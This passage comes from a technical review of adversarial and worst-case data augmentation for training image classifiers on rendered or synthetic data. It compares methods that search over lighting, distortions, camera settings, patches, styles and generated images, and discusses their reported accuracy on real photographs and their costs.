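Liu and colleagues tested worst-case lighting on real photographs. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and in two of three conditions added 100 rendered images of oranges. One of these conditions lit the oranges at random. In the other, the program changed the light step by step until the current network made a mistake, for at most 30 steps, and repeated the search in every epoch. The test set consisted of 500 photographs of real oranges in a laboratory, with a projector casting different patterns of light on them. Average accuracy over five networks was

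- 4.6% without the renders,
- 40.4% with randomly lit renders,
- 65.8% with renders under worst-case light.

Stronger changes alone probably don't explain the 25.4-point advantage over random lighting. If each step of 0.05 is a distance in the space of lighting coefficients, the search could move the lighting at most 1.5 from the original, while a typical random light was about 3.5 away.

However, the test is narrow because every photograph shows an orange, so a network that predicts "orange" for any round object under strange light would get a perfect score. All three kinds of network still got about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so they don't predict "orange" indiscriminately, but they might do so under the projector's lighting. Photographs of a few other objects in the same laboratory would have shown whether they do. The networks were also trained mostly on real photographs, so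 the experiment measures robustness to unusual light more than the loss of accuracy from training on renders.

Finding a worst-case light took a few seconds per image on 2018 hardware, which is practical for 100 images per epoch. But at three seconds each, the 1.3 million images in Jin and Rinard's traffic-sign training would take about 45 days.

### A network that learns which distortions to apply

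In DeceptionNet, Zakharov and colleagues avoid a separate search for each image by training a second network, the deception network, which takes a synthetic image and outputs distortions for it. Training alternates between the two networks, with one held fixed while the other learns. The deception network learns to raise the recognition network's loss, and the recognition network learns from both the distorted and the original images.

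The deception network cannot change pixels freely. It controls a few modules, each with hard limits:

- a background module that fills in the black area around the object,
- a distortion module that bends the image as if it were printed on rubber,
- a noise module that adds at most 1% of the pixel range,
- a light module that sets the direction and colour of a lamp and the strength of ambient light, diffuse reflection and glossy highlights.

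A developer using this design must list the likely differences between renders and photographs, but does not need to know which matter most. The light module also needs a map of the direction each visible surface faces, which a renderer can supply.

The main test is much closer than the orange experiment to the problem of training on renders. The networks learned to recognize 11 household and workshop objects from renders on black backgrounds, then classified real images of the same objects in cluttered rooms. Zakharov and colleagues also trained a version that used the same modules and limits but chose the settings at random. Ordinary training gave 42.9% accuracy, random distortions 53.1% and learned distortions 95.8%. On new recordings of three of the objects, the figures were 63.1%, 77.2% and 99.0%.

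Adding the modules one at a time shows where the improvement came from:

| Modules in the deception network | Accuracy on real images (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9 |
| Background | 74.8 |
| + noise | 77.6 |
| + distortion | 78.7 |
| + light | 95.8 |

The light module adds 17.1 points, which is strong evidence that shading was a large part of the gap for these objects. The background module adds even more, and by itself it beats the random version of the whole system by more than 20 points. That comparison may overstate the benefit of learned distortions. The background module produces only simple patterns until it is trained to make confusing ones, so the classifier may never have seen realistic clutter in the random version. Pasting the objects onto random photographs, a common technique, would have been a stronger baseline.

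The improvement did not extend to the object's orientation, which the same network also estimated. The average error was 52.6 degrees with random distortions and 51.9 with learned ones, and adding the light module increased the error slightly. These results used depth measurements as well as colour images. With colour images alone, classification accuracy was 84.8%.

Street scenes were a harder test, in which the network had to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The standard score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), takes the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labels assign to a class, divides it by the number that either assigns to it, and averages the result over classes. Zakharov and colleagues trained the network on SYNTHIA, a set of renders of a virtual city, and tested it on Cityscapes, a set of photographs from 50 real cities. It scored 19.8%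 with ordinary training, 22.3% with random distortions and 27.5% with learned distortions. Training on Cityscapes itself gave 59.5%, so most of the gap remained.

None of the modules puts an obstacle in front of the object. Zakharov and colleagues also suspect that their system misses some visual effects, because methods that train on real images from the test setting still did better.

### Learning the allowed lighting changes from photographs

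Instead of writing down how light behaves, a program can learn it from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, used an existing collection of about 1,000 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. They trained a network g that takes a photograph x and a list of 256 numbers z and returns the same scene in different light. The allowed changes are then

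$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

and PGD searches over z instead of over the pixels. At the largest allowed size, the worst-case images begin to show dark shadows across parts of the scene, an effect that is beyond Liu and colleagues' renderer.

The method needs pairs of photographs that differ only in the effect of interest. For lighting, this means photographing each scene repeatedly under different lighting while nothing in it moves. The photographs do not need to show the objects the classifier will recognize, and the learned lighting changes worked on scenes outside the training set. A developer without photographs of traffic signs might therefore learn lighting changes from photographs of living rooms and apply them to rendered signs, although Wong and Kolter did not test the method on renders.

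Their approach also makes the covering assumption measurable. They searched the learned set for the closest image to each real photograph in a test pair and found an average error of 0.006. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, pixels typically differ by about 20 steps out of 255. The set therefore comes close to most real lighting changes but does not strictly contain them.

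The test task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Training | Real photographs in varied light | Worst-case light from the learned set |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs in all 25 lights | 45.2 | 27.1 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 41.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst-case samples from the learned set | 41.7 | 35.4 |

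Adversarial training clearly does best under worst-case lighting. On real photographs, however, it beats training on random samples from the same learned set by only 0.2 points, and training on the relit photographs beats both. A developer who wants accuracy under ordinary lighting changes would gain almost nothing here from searching for the worst case.

Wong and Kolter saw the same pattern when they learned a set of image changes from 12 kinds of damage on CIFAR-10, including fog, snow and blur. Training on random samples from the set gave 90.5% accuracy on damaged images, and training on worst-case samples gave 90.3%. An ordinarily trained network got 67.0%, and two published networks trained against pixel perturbations got 71.2% and 74.4%. On three further kinds of damage (another blur, spatter and oversaturated colour), ordinary training gave 68.1%, while the pixel-trained networks gave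 80.3% and 82.8%. Training against small pixel perturbations evidently can help with changes that do not resemble them, although these networks came from different training programs, which may explain some of the gains.

On one graphics card, the lighting network took 16 hours of computation and adversarial training took 12, with images of only 125 by 187 pixels.

### Camera angles and patches, where gradients mislead

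Gradients work less well for camera angles and obstacles than for light. When a sign turns slightly, a strip of background appears at its edge and the pixels there change abruptly. The loss can then jump, and a search that only follows the gradient gets stuck. An obstacle's position has no gradient because the obstacle moves in whole pixels.

*Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent* (Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter) combines gradients with random sampling. The method draws several candidate settings from a normal distribution and takes a few gradient steps from each to increase the loss. It then moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the candidates with the highest loss, and repeats.

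They tried this on three-dimensional models of 56 traffic signs. In the larger of two experiments, the search controlled 17 settings for the camera, the position and colour of the light, and the sign's material. Each setting could change by up to 20% of its range. A classifier trained in the ordinary way got about 95% of unaltered renders right, but 20% under worst-case settings. Training on unlimited randomly varied renders left worst-case accuracy at 20%, while training on the worst cases raised it to 63%. Accuracy on unaltered renders fell slightly, to about 93%.

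Domain randomization thus gave no protection against the worst combinations of settings, even though each setting was within the range it covered. Whether this matters on the road depends on how often such combinations occur, and Venkatesh and colleagues tested the sign classifiers only on renders. The test set had only one starting scene per sign, so each sign counts for 1.8 percentage points. The search evaluated the network 225 times per image, compared with eight gradient steps in Jin and Rinard's program.

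Their second experiment comes closest to a worst-case occluder. A patch attack replaces a small square of the image:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot c$$

Here m is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, c is the content of the patch, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The content can take any value, so the patch can completely hide part of the object. The search chooses both the content and the position.

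Venkatesh and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the image. Such a patch reduces an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to nearly zero. Networks trained on patches optimized for both position and content reached 60% accuracy under the strongest patches. Optimizing only the content and choosing the position at random gave 56%, so most of the protection came from optimizing the content.

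The result may not carry over to branches and leaves, because an optimized patch contains patterns that the network classifies as something else, while a leaf mostly just hides what is behind it. Training against patches may teach a network to ignore a small misleading region but not to recognize an object that is partly hidden. Filling the patch with plain colours or pictures of leaves, and searching only for its worst position, would imitate occlusion more closely.

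On traffic signs, a patch in the worst-case position can also hide the detail that determines the label. An airplane usually remains recognizable with 6% of the picture covered, but on a speed-limit sign that fills a 32 by 32 image, a patch of the same size could cover most of one digit, and a search for the highest loss would tend to put it there. The developer would have to use smaller patches or keep them off the parts that distinguish one sign from another.

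The radar program of Camus and colleagues is the closest work to occluder training with a test on real images. It erases random bright points on a vehicle but does not search for the points whose removal would be most damaging, and the ablation did not measure the effect of erasing separately.

### Worst-case styles and generated images

More recent work searches over broader changes in appearance. Much of it uses PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a network on one style and test it on the other three. PACS contains no rendered images, so a good result shows that a method copes with a change of style but doesn't show that it closes the gap between renders and photographs.

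*Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on AdvST, an earlier method that searches for image transformation settings that hurt the network's performance. As in the method of Volpi and colleagues, a penalty keeps the transformed image close to the original in the network's internal features. On PACS, ordinary training reached 57.80% accuracy, AdvST 67.06%, and the new method 69.46%. With only a tenth of the training images, the new method raised accuracy from 49.26% to 58.73%.

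These gains over AdvST come from adjusting the learning rate, not from a better search for images. The program tracks the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a tiny difference in the network's parameters grows during training, and lowers the learning rate when the exponent rises. The result is still relevant to adversarial training on renders because it suggests that how a network learns from difficult images can matter about as much as how the program finds them. Average training time rose only slightly, from 1.90 to 1.99 hours.

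Image generators allow much larger changes. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The method first generates 32 varied reference images for each class. It then adjusts a small number of the generator's parameters so that new images raise the current classifier's loss while staying close to the references. The classifier trains on these images and the original ones, and the cycle runs eight times.

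PAPT++ reached 73.43% accuracy on PACS, compared with 72.72% for its predecessor, PAPT, and 46.60% for training on the original images alone. Very little of the gain over the original images comes from the worst-case search, since removing the term that rewards a high loss lowered accuracy by only 0.76 points, to 72.67%. On VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, the same term added 1.96 points. These results are averages over three runs, and the 0.76-point difference on PACS could easily be chance.

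Most of the improvement therefore comes from having generated images at all. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of real images, which presumably included many photographs, cartoons and sketches of the objects in PACS. A developer who uses it therefore still relies on real images, even without photographs from the place of deployment.

The experiments also show that a wide search can make the labels wrong. Xu and colleagues classified the generated pictures with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP's classification matched the intended class for 93.1% of the pictures without the worst-case term and for 87.5% with it. When they removed the requirement to stay close to the references, the match rate fell to 61.8%, and accuracy on PACS fell to 70.65%. A generator can raise the loss by producing a picture labelled "dog" that no longer looks like a dog. A small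 pixel limit prevents this because it barely lets the image change, but a generator needs some other model of what belongs to the class.

### Random styles without a search

Methods that don't search for the worst case can also achieve large gains on real images. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026) repaints frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V in the styles of 10,000 randomly chosen paintings. Its method, StyleMixDG, makes several repainted copies of each frame, uses a copy 80% of the time and the original otherwise, and randomly changes colour and brightness. The networks label the pixels of street scenes and are tested on photographs from three driving datasets.

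StyleMixDG raised average mIoU from 24.78% to 39.54% with ResNet-50, and from 30.48% to 41.41% with the larger ResNet-101. DIDEX, the best of the more complicated methods in the comparison, reached 47.5% with ResNet-101. But StyleMixDG needs no changes to the network or the loss, and it can repaint all the frames before training starts.

Variety mattered more than realism. Styles taken from paintings worked better than styles taken from the real driving photographs used for testing. Drawing on 10,000 styles also helped more than making three copies of each frame in the same 15 styles. The SynthRender experiments of Araya-Martinez and colleagues had also suggested that variety matters more than realism.

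This agrees with the idea that a classifier transfers better when it cannot rely on fine texture. Applying a painting style replaces an image's textures and colours but keeps most outlines. Traffic signs would need more care because their colours also carry meaning.

Simple changes of colour and brightness provide much of the benefit of StyleMixDG. In a test with a different network design, the score was 31.46% with ordinary training, 37.89% with these changes alone and 40.68% with StyleMixDG. Eisenhardt and colleagues did not test whether searching for the worst painting would work better than choosing one at random.

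### Requirements, costs and gains on real images

The methods are hard to rank by accuracy because they tackle different tasks. A more useful comparison is how much each gains on real images from choosing the worst case instead of a random one:

| What the search changes | What the developer must supply | Cost of the search | Worst-case against random changes, on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (Jin and Rinard) | a size limit | 8 gradient steps per image | no random control on signs |
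| Light (Liu and colleagues) | 3D models | a few seconds per image | 65.8% v 40.4%, oranges only |
| Background, noise, shape and light (Zakharov and colleagues) | a module and limits for each effect | training a second network | 95.8% v 53.1%, 11 objects |
| Light (Wong and Kolter) | repeated photographs of the same scenes | 28 hours in total | 41.7% v 41.5%, materials |
| Camera, light and material (Venkatesh and colleagues) | 3D models and ranges | 225 evaluations per image | no test on photographs |
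| Generated images (Xu and colleagues) | class names and a pretrained generator | up to 17.7 GB of graphics memory | 73.4% v 72.7%, PACS |

The gain from the search is large in two rows and close to zero in two others. In both rows with almost no gain, the random changes came from a model trained on real images. Random samples from such a model may already cover most of what the test images contain, so a search can add little. In the rows with a large gain, researchers had written the random changes by hand, and many of those changes may have been irrelevant. This would explain why the results differ, but four experiments on different tasks cannot establish it.

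If this is right, searching for the worst light or style is most worthwhile when a developer can describe an effect but has no data on how it varies in reality. A developer with a good model of the variation could sample from it at random and save the computation. Pixel perturbations can still help, because they can disturb features that nobody thought to vary. In the 2022 radar experiments, adding them to domain randomization raised accuracy further.
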